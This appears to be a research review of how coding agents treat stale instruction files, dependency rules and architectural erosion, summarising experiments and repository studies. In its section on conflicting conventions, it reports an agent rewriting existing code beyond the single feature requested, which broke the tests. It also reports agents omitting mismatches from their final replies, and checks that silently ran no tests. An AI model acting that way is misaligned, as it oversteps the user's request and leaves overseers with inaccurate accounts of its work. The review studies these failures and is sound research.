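A sentence about architecture can describe the code as it is or state what the developers want it to become. Perry and Wolf made a similar distinction between using an architectural style descriptively, to summarise a system's arrangement, and prescriptively, to limit it. A dependency rule is always prescriptive, since it restricts future code, but a reader may also take it as a description and assume that the existing code complies.

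If `reports/yearly.py` still imports `psycopg`, the library project's rule is a goal that the code doesn't fully meet. A new colleague who noticed the import could ask whether the team is removing it, has allowed an exception or has dropped the rule. An agent starting a fresh session has only the rule and the import, and can't tell from them which is true.

Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the library project, that takes one more sentence:

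```
- Only files in `db/` may import `psycopg`. Other folders call functions from `db/`.
  `reports/yearly.py` still breaks this rule. We are moving its queries; don't copy it.
```

The added sentence will be out of date once someone fixes `reports/yearly.py`. A check that runs whenever the code changes could catch this if it also reports exceptions that are no longer needed.

*Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) describes a similar solution for known divergences. An engineer could tag a divergence to hide it, and the tool would show it again if the underlying calls changed. In the library project, this would hide the old import in `reports/yearly.py` but show a new one in `reports/monthly.py`.

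### File paths and context rot

Instruction files were much more accurate about where things are. Ghimire and Damian extracted 41,090 path claims, which are mentions of a folder or file such as `db/loans.py`, and could not find 2,182 of the paths (5.3%). Many of these were not real errors, because the extractor also picked up placeholders, generated files and paths on a user's own computer. In a random sample of 180 missing paths, 76 were genuine mistakes. Applying that share to all the missing paths gives the error rate:

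```
2,182 × 76/180 ≈ 921 real errors
921 / 41,090   ≈ 2.2%
```

The same calculation gives 3.5% for README files, which people write mainly for other people.

The gap between 2.2% and 18% is partly because a path claim is correct if one file or folder exists, while a single import anywhere in the covered folders breaks a dependency rule. Developers or agents also fixed stale path claims more often than broken rules. Of the path claims that were correct at first, 2.6% went stale during a median of less than two months, and 61% of these were corrected or removed, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. Of the 51 rules that the checker flagged as broken when written, 50 were still broken at the last commit.

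Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, call the growing mismatch between an instruction file and its project "context rot". The term more often refers to the decline in a model's performance as its input gets longer. They tested whether DOCER, an existing tool for finding outdated references in README files, could also detect such mismatches in instruction files. The tool looks for names of functions, files and libraries that were in the code when someone first committed the instruction file but have since disappeared.

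DOCER flagged at least one reference as stale in 82 of 356 repositories (23.0%). This rate counts repositories, which had about 51 references each on average, so it looks much worse than the figures for paths. Of the 18,048 references, DOCER flagged 230 (1.27%). One of the researchers inspected 50 of those and found that 32 (64%) were genuinely stale, which would lower the share to about 0.8%. One genuine case was a path in the AGENTS.md of Rolldown, a JavaScript tool, to a file that no longer existed.

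Ghimire and Damian's data give a similar result if you count only paths that existed when someone added the claim. There were 445 such stale claims at the last commit, or 1.1% of the total. The two results are not fully independent, because both studies drew on data from Galster and colleagues.

A tool like DOCER can't find the most common problem with dependency rules. It discards any name that was missing from the start, so it also misses a planned folder that nobody built. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the real path errors were there when the path was written and that 44% appeared later, when the path went stale. A dependency rule can also be broken while every name in it is still valid. In the library project, for example, `db/` and `psycopg` both exist regardless of what `reports/` imports.

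Stale text is harmful only if an agent acts on it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents acted on it in two of three test cases, and only when their task led them to what the outdated line described.

### New breaks in agent-assisted and other commits

Ghimire and Damian also compared how often exposed commits added new breaks. They counted a commit as agent-assisted if its message, its author's account or its pull request showed a trace of an agent. Commits by bots that update dependencies or run automated builds were left out. These are the results:

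| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed commits | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Flagged by the checker as adding a break | 7 | 23 |
| Confirmed by a person | 5 | 9 |
| Confirmed breaks per 1,000 exposed commits | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Commits that removed forbidden imports | 2 | 27 |

Agent-assisted commits added breaks at a rate of 0.29% (5/1,728), about 1.8 times the 0.16% rate (9/5,752) for other commits. The agent-assisted breaks included importing a graphical toolkit into a layer that was supposed to be independent of it, and importing a user-interface library directly instead of through the project's own wrapper.

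Chance could easily produce this difference. Agent-assisted commits made up 23.1% of the total, so at equal rates they would account for about 3.2 of the 14 breaks. If each break independently had a 23.1% chance of coming from an agent-assisted commit, five or more would do so about 20% of the time.

The projects also differ in how strict their rules are and how much they use agents. Ghimire and Damian therefore compared the two groups within each project and combined the results with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio:

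```
odds ratio = Σ (a × d / n)  /  Σ (b × c / n)      (summed over projects)

a = agent-assisted commits with a break     b = agent-assisted commits without one
c = other commits with a break              d = other commits without one
n = all exposed commits in the project
```

In an invented example, two of 50 agent-assisted commits and four of 200 other commits break a rule in one project. A second project has 450 agent-assisted commits and 300 others, and none breaks a rule. Added together, the agent-assisted commits look better, with 2 breaks in 500 compared with 4 in 500. But in the only project with any breaks, their rate is 4%, twice that of the other commits. The second project adds zero to both sums in the odds ratio, which is therefore (2 × 196) / (48 × 4), or about 2.0.

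In the real data, the odds ratio was 2.6 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 10.2, p = 0.21). The interval is consistent with agent-assisted commits having somewhat lower odds of a break than other commits, the same odds, or odds ten times as high. Only eight of the 51 projects with both kinds of commits had a confirmed break, so leaving out a single project could move the odds ratio to as low as 1.9 or as high as 5.4.

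The simple ratio of 1.8 also depends on the manual review. Before the review, the checker had flagged 0.4% of the commits in each group. Reviewers then rejected two of the seven flagged agent-assisted commits and 14 of the 23 others. The study does not mention hiding each commit's group from the reviewers, so their expectations could have influenced borderline cases. The within-project comparison depends less on the review, since its odds ratio was already 2.4 beforehand.

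Both rates are low, but, as in Voria and colleagues' study, many of the commits may have had nothing to do with the rule. The rate among commits that needed a new database query would better measure whether agents follow the `db/` rule. The comparison also doesn't account for commit size. If agent-assisted commits tend to be larger, there are more chances for each one to include a forbidden import.

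### Why a firm answer would need about 54,000 commits

Ghimire and Damian estimate that it would take about 54,000 exposed commits, seven times their sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A standard formula for comparing two proportions reproduces the figure:

```
h = 2 arcsin √(5/1,728) − 2 arcsin √(9/5,752) ≈ 0.0285

(1.96 + 0.84)² / h² ≈ 9,660

N × 0.231 × 0.769 = 9,660, so N ≈ 54,000
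```

Here, h is the difference between the two rates on a scale where chance variation is about the same for small and large rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The last line adjusts for the unequal group sizes, since 23.1% of the commits were agent-assisted and 76.9% were not. With groups of equal size, about 39,000 commits would be enough.

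The study would need this many commits because nearly all commits add no break and so provide little information about the difference. At the observed rate of 14 breaks in 7,480 commits, 54,000 commits would contain only about 100 breaks. Even 54,000 is probably too few, because the formula treats commits as independent, while those from the same project tend to be alike. If the true difference is smaller than 1.8 times, the study would need even more commits.

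### Agent commits without a trace

More data would not help identify commits by agents that leave no trace. If the "other" group contains many of these commits, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

The size of this error depends on how researchers look for agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods. Searching by the agent's account alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Ghimire and Damian avoided the largest errors by using three kinds of trace. They found 1,397 commits from messages and accounts, and another 331 from pull requests.

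Other agent commits carry no trace of the agent. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, report that more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits. Some of those projects may not have been using the agent, but others may have turned off its signature. In Zarzycki's census, 7.4% of the instruction files with rules on commit messages prohibited crediting an AI, while 3.5% required it.

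To see how much this could matter, suppose that 20% of the "other" commits were really agents' work and that these broke rules as often as the marked ones. The rate for purely human commits, x, would then be:

```
0.156% = 0.2 × 0.289% + 0.8 × x
x ≈ 0.123%
```

Agents would then have broken rules 2.3 times as often as people, instead of 1.8 times. The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the real share.

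### What an import check cannot measure

An import check can show which folder imports `psycopg`, but not whether each folder still does the job the developers gave it. The general function `run(sql)`, for example, would pass the check despite defeating the purpose of the `db/` rule.

It also can't trace data through the code. Suppose the team decided that members' addresses must never appear in statistics. The code in `reports/` may import functions from `db/`, and one of those functions might return an address along with the loan dates. The code could then violate the decision using only allowed imports. Ghimire and Damian plan to study responsibilities and data flow next, possibly by having a language model map written descriptions to the code for a reflexion model.

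You also can't tell from a forbidden import why it is there. The import in `reports/monthly.py` could be a mistake, a temporary step in a migration, or an exception that the team agreed on. To find out which, you need an ADR, a review thread or someone who remembers. The researchers also found such judgements the most difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed two sets of labels independently of each other, and they agreed on 94% of the missing paths but only 84% of the rules flagged as already broken when they were written.

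All these results come from public projects and instruction files that apply to the whole project. A company may have stricter reviews and fewer broken rules, or older code and more unfinished migrations. The method would work equally well on private code, and a company could also ask the people who wrote the rules what they meant.

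## What agents do when the instruction file and the code disagree

When existing code breaks a rule in the instruction file, an agent writing new code can follow the rule or match the existing code, but not both. In experiments with outdated coding conventions, agents nearly always followed the file, even when they had noticed the conflict. Following the file is right if the rule states a goal the team is still working towards, but wrong if the team has dropped the rule without updating the file.

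### Forty projects with an outdated convention

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with a passing test suite and an instruction file that contradicted the code. In one project, the file specified `print()` for status messages, while the existing modules used `logging`. In others, the file specified `logging` and the code used `print()`. All 16 kinds of convention appeared in both directions, so a model's own preference couldn't favour the file or the code overall.

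The agents had to add a feature from a request that described only its behaviour, but the new code involved four or five choices between the two conventions. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted each project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project on that computer, contained an extra sentence. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

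| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that matched the code (%) | Runs that reported the conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | 7.5 | 79 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code | yes | 94.4 | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex | no | 0.8 | 2 of 80 | 20 | 63 of 80 |
| Codex | yes | 88.3 | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of all choices and the code in 4.2%. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. With the sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of all choices.

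Claude Code usually described the conflict in its final reply, but treated the code as at fault. One reply listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed after 17 of these 20 runs. In one case, Codex had replaced the `Column` enumeration with string constants, and the tests could no longer import it.

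Such a failure isn't always a bug, because a team that wanted the new convention would have updated the tests too. But the user had asked for one feature, not changes throughout the project. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommends asking the user before a potentially costly action if an instruction seems out of line with what the user wants. The agents in this experiment ran unattended and couldn't ask, so they might behave differently in an interactive session.

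### Why the file prevails

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message immediately after the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions. The code arrives later, as the output of a tool that opens a file.

AI developers train models to give these sources different priorities. The training data in *IH-Challenge* (2026) ranks instructions from the developer first, then the user, then tools, and the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A sample prompt in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) lists code and retrieved documents among the text with the lowest priority. This ranking protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or file. Xu and Wu argue that the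 ranking also gives an outdated line in CLAUDE.md priority over the code that line once described.

Two predictions made from this account both held. The first was that agents would follow the file even after noticing that it conflicted with the code. Claude Code did, so ignorance of the code can't explain its choices. Claude Code also introduces the instruction file with forceful text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Codex adds no such text and followed the file even more often.

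The second prediction was that the extra sentence would reverse the outcome. This is weaker evidence, because almost any explanation predicts that agents will follow the code more often when told to. Without that sentence, agents might prefer the file because they assume developers wrote the rule for a reason, or because an explicit rule is easier to apply than a pattern across several modules.

An earlier experiment suggests that agents favor written rules over code even without the instruction file's special position. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put the rules in `STYLE.md`, an ordinary project file that agents had to open with tools, as they would open code. In all 39 trials, agents followed the written standard on every decision where it conflicted with the code, even when the standard required the worse practice, such as dividing money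 into floating-point numbers where the code used whole cents.

However, the tasks seem to have told agents to reread the standard, which could have given it some of the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the outcome was due to authority, the form of the text or the order of reading.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts between instructions in different places. Across nine models, project files had the same priority as system prompts and user instructions, and higher priority than tool and skill descriptions. This supports the idea that the source of an instruction matters. But the result for tool descriptions may not apply to tool output, and the experiment did not test conflicts between instructions and code.

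A more direct test would keep the outdated rule the same and change only how it reaches the model. One group of agents would get the rule in AGENTS.md, and another would find it in a document nobody had told them to read. A third would get the rule in AGENTS.md, plus an excerpt of the existing code in the user's request. If the explanation is correct, agents in the second and third groups should follow the rule much less often than those in the first.

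Xu and Wu also had no runs without the outdated line, so their results don't show what would happen if a team simply deleted it. Mohammadi and colleagues did include such a condition, with ten trials for each row:

| Written standard | Decisions that followed the better practice (%) |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100 |
| None, but the code shows the better practice | 33 |
| Demands the worse practice | 0 |

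Agents therefore did worse with an outdated standard than with none, but even without one they copied the code's convention only a third of the time. If that also holds for the 40 projects, the extra sentence both cancelled the effect of the outdated line and made agents look for conventions they would otherwise have missed.

### Outdated commands and paths

An agent that uses `print()` instead of `logging` gets no error message, but a command that names a missing folder fails. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real instructions that named outdated paths. Treude and Baltes had called for this kind of controlled experiment when they described context rot.

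The instructions came from three active projects:

- pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, had a test command that named a folder its developers had since moved.
- aghub, a Rust project, had a procedure for adding a component that put the new code in an old location.
- cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, named the wrong file for part of its interface.

All three had once been correct, and survived between two and 13 later edits of their instruction files. The researchers left each instruction outdated, corrected it or removed it, and had Claude Code fix small bugs under each version. There were 22 tasks and 732 runs, with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

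| Instruction | Outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The file location had no effect because none of the tasks required that file. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three versions, so a study that measured only whether the bug was fixed would have found no problem.

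The extra effort was clearest for Sonnet with the test command, where it needed about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This result is tentative because it is no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers couldn't detect a difference in overall effort for Haiku, whose runs varied widely, or for either model in the other two cases.

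More worryingly, some checks tested nothing. Because the old folder was gone, the test program pytest found no tests and returned an error. But agents had passed its output through a second command that shortened it, so the shell reported that command's success instead of the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the bug fix ran no tests. None of the 40 runs with the corrected command had this problem.

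Agents usually recovered quickly from following an outdated path. Of the 133 runs that used one while the instruction still named it, 130 found the current path, typically within two tool calls and mostly by searching the repository. But only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the mismatch, and none suggested correcting the instruction. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session starts with the same outdated instruction. The task was only to fix a bug, so this doesn't show that agents would refuse to update the file if asked.

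Whether Sonnet told the user that the test folder was missing depended on when it found out. In one set of 20 runs, it usually found out while checking its fix, and it told the user in 17 of those runs. In another 20 runs, it found out earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never told the user.

Removing an outdated instruction helped less than correcting it. Without the test command, Sonnet still needed 7.8 tool calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

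These recoveries are weak evidence of how agents handle outdated architectural rules, because breaking or following such a rule rarely causes an error. If the `db/` rule in the library project is obsolete, an agent that follows it writes an unnecessary function, but the report works and the tests pass, so nothing prompts the agent to look for a newer rule. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on using agents in a complex codebase, describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring.

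### A migration goal or an obsolete rule

In all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, the file was the outdated source. An agent in a real repository can't assume that. Suppose a developer on the library project asks for a monthly report. AGENTS.md allows only `db/` to import `psycopg`, but `reports/yearly.py` imports it too. Two different histories could have led to this:

- **Migration:** The team recently adopted the rule and hasn't yet moved the old query out of `yearly.py`. The new report should call a function in `db/`.
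- **Obsolete rule:** The team used to follow the rule, but later set up a read-only copy of the database that reports may query directly. `yearly.py` shows the new approach, and the new report should use it too.

When an instruction file and the code disagree, the rule may be outdated or the code may be wrong. An agent that reads only the rule and the code can't tell which to follow. Anthropic offers a command that searches instruction files for outdated or conflicting content, but someone still has to decide whether the rule or the code is right.

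Most of the broken dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found had been broken since they were written. Some were migration goals, but others may have been plans that the team later dropped, or rules with unstated exceptions. The project histories were also short, so rules had little time to become obsolete.

Other instructions go out of date quickly. After Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its files for agents still described the dashboard as using React 18. According to Xu and Wu, for 13 days the file contained an instruction to skip React 19 patterns.

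The Git history can help distinguish the two cases. In the library project, this command lists the commits that added or removed a mention of `psycopg`:

```
git log -S "psycopg" --oneline -- AGENTS.md reports/
```

If the import in `yearly.py` is older than the rule, the rule is probably a migration goal, though the team may have abandoned the migration. If the import came later, the rule may be obsolete, or the import may be a violation that nobody noticed. In either case, the agent would need an up-to-date ADR or an answer from a developer to be sure.

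### Testing the one-sentence remedy on a migration

Now suppose that the developer has added Xu and Wu's sentence to their personal instruction file. The result for the monthly report depends on which history is true:

| | The rule is a migration goal | The rule is obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the file | Adds a function to `db/`, as the team wants | Adds an unnecessary function to `db/` |
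| Agent follows the code | Adds another import that the team must remove | Queries the copy directly, as the team wants |

The sentence changes the agent's behaviour from the first row to the second. During the migration, the agent would open `yearly.py`, copy its direct import into `monthly.py` and mention the conflict in its final reply. The developer could still correct the new file, but only after reading the reply and realising that the agent should have followed the instruction file instead of the existing code.

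To see how much this matters, suppose that agents follow the file and the code at the same rates as in the 40 projects, whichever source is right. These are the expected numbers of correct choices in 100 conflicts:

| Mix of conflicts | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 migration goals, 20 obsolete rules | 73 | 18 to 25 |
| 20 migration goals, 80 obsolete rules | 21 | 73 to 75 |

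The ranges account for the 8.6% of choices that didn't match the code even with the sentence, since some of those may have matched the file. At these rates, and if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the sentence helps only when more than about half of the conflicts come from obsolete rules.

Real migration rules may give the agent more information. The Material UI rule that Ghimire and Damian found says that the project is "actively removing" the library. An agent that applied the sentence literally would still copy the old imports, but a capable model might infer that the team wants to replace the existing code. Xu and Wu didn't test a migration rule, so their results don't show which an agent would do.

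The sentence is in one developer's personal file, so that developer's agent might also add imports that colleagues' agents are removing. Xu and Wu suggest that vendors could put the same rule in the system prompt. Users wouldn't have to add it themselves, but it would affect every team in the middle of a migration.

They also suggest training models to check descriptions against the code while still following rules. For example, an instruction to run the tests before committing is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" is a description. This distinction doesn't resolve the `db/` case, because the line about `psycopg` is a rule that an agent can also check against the code, and a violation doesn't show that the rule is invalid.

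The part of the sentence about reporting inconsistencies is useful in either case. A team could keep that part and replace the general preference for existing code with something more specific:

```
If AGENTS.md and the existing code disagree:
- If AGENTS.md says we are replacing the old code, follow AGENTS.md.
- Otherwise, ask which is current before you write code that depends on it.
- Don't rewrite existing code just to resolve the conflict.
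- List every conflict in your final reply.
```

This wording is untested, and it works only if the team marks its migrations in AGENTS.md. An unattended agent would also need a default for when nobody can answer. If the code already violated a dependency rule when the rule was written, following the file in new code is probably the better default, because the violation alone isn't evidence that the team changed its mind.

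Some projects can use separate folders to show which code is being replaced. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a team used Claude Code to move software from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The old code was in a read-only folder whose CLAUDE.md described it as a reference, and the new code had its own folder and conventions. The library project can't separate its code this way because `yearly.py` and `monthly.py` belong in the same folder. Its developers would have to identify the old import in AGENTS.md instead.

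## How code structure changes over many agent sessions

Most of the studies so far examined single tasks or single commits. A codebase can also get worse through a long series of changes that each look acceptable, as when the share of duplicated chains in RepoReuse rose over five tasks. In longer laboratory experiments, agents' code became more complicated and repetitive as they extended it. But a study of real Java projects found no detectable increase in architectural smells in the six months after developers adopted agents. An architectural smell is a structural pattern, such as a dependency cycle, that breaks a general design principle and that a program can detect without knowing what the developers intended.

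### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 programming problems split into 196 stages, with three to eight stages per problem. At each stage, the agent starts a fresh session with a new specification and its code from the previous stage, but it never sees the tests. The specification describes only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and build on it in later stages.

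In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files and plain text patterns. Later stages add two more languages, patterns based on the code's syntax, automatic fixes, and finally three further languages. An agent that spreads Python-specific logic throughout the program in the first stage has much more to rewrite later.

Orlanski and colleagues measure structure with two scores:

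```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern / all lines
```

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly one more than its number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops. The wasteful patterns come from a list of 137 rules.

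Suppose the library project has a function `monthly_report()` with a complexity of 14 and 64 lines. Its mass is 14 × 8 = 112. If all the other functions are simple and have a combined mass of 28, erosion is 112/140, or 80%. If an agent splits the function into two with complexities of 8 and 7, erosion falls to zero, even though the program makes the same decisions as before. This score has little to do with what Perry and Wolf call erosion, which is violating the architecture.

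None of the 15 models, which date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, passed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. Erosion rose between the first and last stage in 77% of the series, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one series by Claude Opus 4.7, the `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over the series' eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

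For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python repositories. The latest versions averaged 34% erosion and 19% verbosity, compared with 68% and 44% for the agents' programs. However, human programmers did not attempt the 36 problems, and a mature project is very different from a small program written in a few sessions.

Human projects also got worse. Erosion rose in 53% of the repositories for which the researchers could compare a first and last commit, and verbosity rose in 68%, not far below the agents' 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, and verbosity about seven times as fast. But the steps are not equivalent, because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while a repository's step is the gap between two randomly chosen commits, which could be one small fix or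 a year of work.

### What quality prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues then tried two longer prompts. The agents received them at every stage, much as they would an instruction file. One listed faults to avoid, including oversized functions, deep nesting and variables used only once. The other told the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, and repeated most of the list. The figures are percentages averaged over all stages:

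| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, faults listed | Erosion, plan first | Stages passed, plain | Stages passed, faults listed | Stages passed, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64 | 42 | 55 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51 | 28 | 39 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 21 | 29 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Both prompts produced much cleaner code from the start, but the code generally still got worse from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of faults produced code that improved between the first stage and the last. Some of the gain is unsurprising, because the list includes patterns that the scores count. The prompts also raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average, and the share of stages passed mostly fell.

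It is unclear how much a high erosion score matters to whoever makes the next change. The score had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50).

### The same changes in two architectures

SlopCodeBench lets the agent choose the architecture, so it can't show how much the architecture affects the outcome. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 60 change requests for two versions of one veterinary clinic application. Each request added or revised a rule for registering a pet owner, such as how to normalise phone numbers.

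One version uses Spring, a common Java framework, and handles the registration in one method, where the agent can keep adding statements. The other uses OfficeFloor, a framework that Sagenschneider created, and handles the registration in a chain of small functions connected by a configuration file. Adding a rule to this version normally means adding a function and a connection.

Sagenschneider tested five conditions. The agent received only the change request, received an added paragraph asking for well-structured code, had to refactor once if an automatic check gave its code a poor score, or saw the scoring formula. In the fifth condition, a second agent reviewed each change and the first revised its code. Ten runs per combination produced 6,000 changes.

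The total amount of complexity hardly depended on the condition. Cyclomatic complexity ended between 597 and 694 in all ten combinations. The distribution of that complexity depended on it much more. These are percentages for the last 12 changes:

| Version and condition | Share of all changes in the most-changed file | Share of complexity in the most complex file |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, bare request | 34.4 | 19.7 |
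| Spring, formula in the prompt | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| OfficeFloor, bare request | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| OfficeFloor, AI reviewer | 15.4 | 13.5 |

With the formula in the prompt, the agent spread the Spring code about as evenly as it had spread the OfficeFloor code without any prompting. In OfficeFloor, the four instruction conditions barely changed the distribution. Only the AI reviewer changed it noticeably, by getting the agent to merge related functions, which concentrated more of the code and the changes in one place.

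To compare the two versions, Sagenschneider calculated how far the instructions moved each measure:

```
spread = (highest average − lowest average) / mean of the averages
         (over the four instruction conditions)
```

The spread in the share of changes made to the most-changed file was 110% in Spring and 11% in OfficeFloor. Across eleven measures of where complexity and changes were located, the spread in Spring was 2.7 to 10 times that in OfficeFloor. On measures of the total amount of complexity and changes, the spread was about the same in both.

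The erosion score from SlopCodeBench does not support this picture. Sagenschneider applied it to the same code, with these results in per cent:

| Condition | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Request for good structure | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Automatic check | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Formula in the prompt | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| AI reviewer | 4.2 | 9.1 |

OfficeFloor scores worse in four of the five conditions, although only the gap under the AI reviewer is statistically clear. Sagenschneider attributes the worse scores to the metric ignoring where complex code is located. Some of the 60 rules need algorithms with many branches, such as a checksum, and these count the same wherever they are. With the bare request, 62% of the mass in Spring's complex functions was in the one class that every new rule has to change, compared with none in OfficeFloor.

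The erosion figures qualify the main finding. Applying the spread formula to this table gives 169% for Spring and 165% for OfficeFloor, a ratio of about 1, so by this measure instructions affected both architectures about equally. They seem to have changed function size in both versions, but changed how code was distributed across files mainly in Spring.

The OfficeFloor repository also contained a guide with instructions to write small functions in a pipeline and not to write a Spring controller. The Spring guide was one short paragraph on following ordinary conventions. Sagenschneider acknowledges that the stable structure could come from the OfficeFloor guide rather than the framework. If so, the experiment would be evidence that an agent can follow a written architectural decision over 60 sessions. Sagenschneider plans to run OfficeFloor without the prescriptive guide, which would help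 separate the two explanations.

The more evenly distributed code had no measured benefit within 60 changes. Changes to the Spring version, which was less evenly distributed, were on average $0.15 cheaper and 48 seconds faster, and a fresh agent could recover slightly more of the rules by reading its finished code. In both versions, the agent implemented nearly every new rule correctly but often broke an earlier one.

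### Java projects before and after adopting agents

Researchers can't give the same changes to two copies of a codebase in real projects, so they have to estimate what would have happened without agents. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java repositories that had adopted agents with 77 similar ones that showed no sign of them when the researchers selected the sample. They dated adoption from the first instruction file or the first commit with an agent's signature, and examined each repository monthly from six months before to six months after.

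The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in repositories that adopted agents with the change in a comparison group over the same period. A statistical model estimates each repository's usual level and the general trend from months without agents, then predicts what each adopter would have looked like without them. The estimated effect is the average gap between the predicted and actual values. This works only if both groups would have developed alike without agents. Their trends before adoption were similar, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

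A tool called Arcan looked for four smells:

- **Cyclic dependency:** parts depend on each other in a loop. In the library project, this would happen if `db/` imported from `reports/` while `reports/` imported from `db/`.
- **Unstable dependency:** a package depends on one that is more likely to change than it is.
- **Hub-like dependency:** a component depends on many others, and many others depend on it.
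- **God component:** one package is oversized and has too many responsibilities.

After adoption, the total number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. The 6.7% fall in smells per thousand lines of code therefore doesn't show that agents improved the architecture. For example, a project with 300 smells in 100,000 lines has a density of 3.0. If it grows to 112,800 lines and 303 smells, its density falls to about 2.7, even if nobody removed any smells. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore advise researchers to report counts as well as densities.

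The lack of a significant change doesn't rule out a real one, because the 95% confidence interval for the smell count runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. Most of the smells counted are also cyclic dependencies, which average 333 per snapshot compared with fewer than ten for each other type, so an increase in the other types would barely change the total. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but this was not significant after correction for testing four types of smell. Arcan also failed on some snapshots, especially those of the largest projects, where architectural problems might be most serious.

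### Projects with and without committed instructions

Measures of complexity inside the code give a less reassuring result. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the open-source repositories from Agarwal and colleagues' study of agent adoption. They divided them by whether the repository contained any AI configuration in November 2025, such as a rules file, coding standards for agents or the definition of a specialised agent. These are the estimated changes after adoption, in per cent, for repositories where an agent was the first visible AI tool:

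| Measure | No configuration | Some configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7 | +26.7 |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1 | +14.0 |
| Density of duplicated lines | +15.4 | +14.2 |
| Commits per month | +37.6 | +27.5 |
| Lines added per month | +48.1 | +68.7 |

Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting. It rose about half as much in repositories with configuration, even though developers and agents added more code there.

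The evidence that a few pages of instructions halve the damage is weak. The difference in complexity is only about 1.3 standard errors, based on the published standard errors and assuming the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The duplication figures are also puzzling, because both are nearly twice the 7.9% that Agarwal and colleagues reported for the whole group, and the two halves should average roughly that figure.

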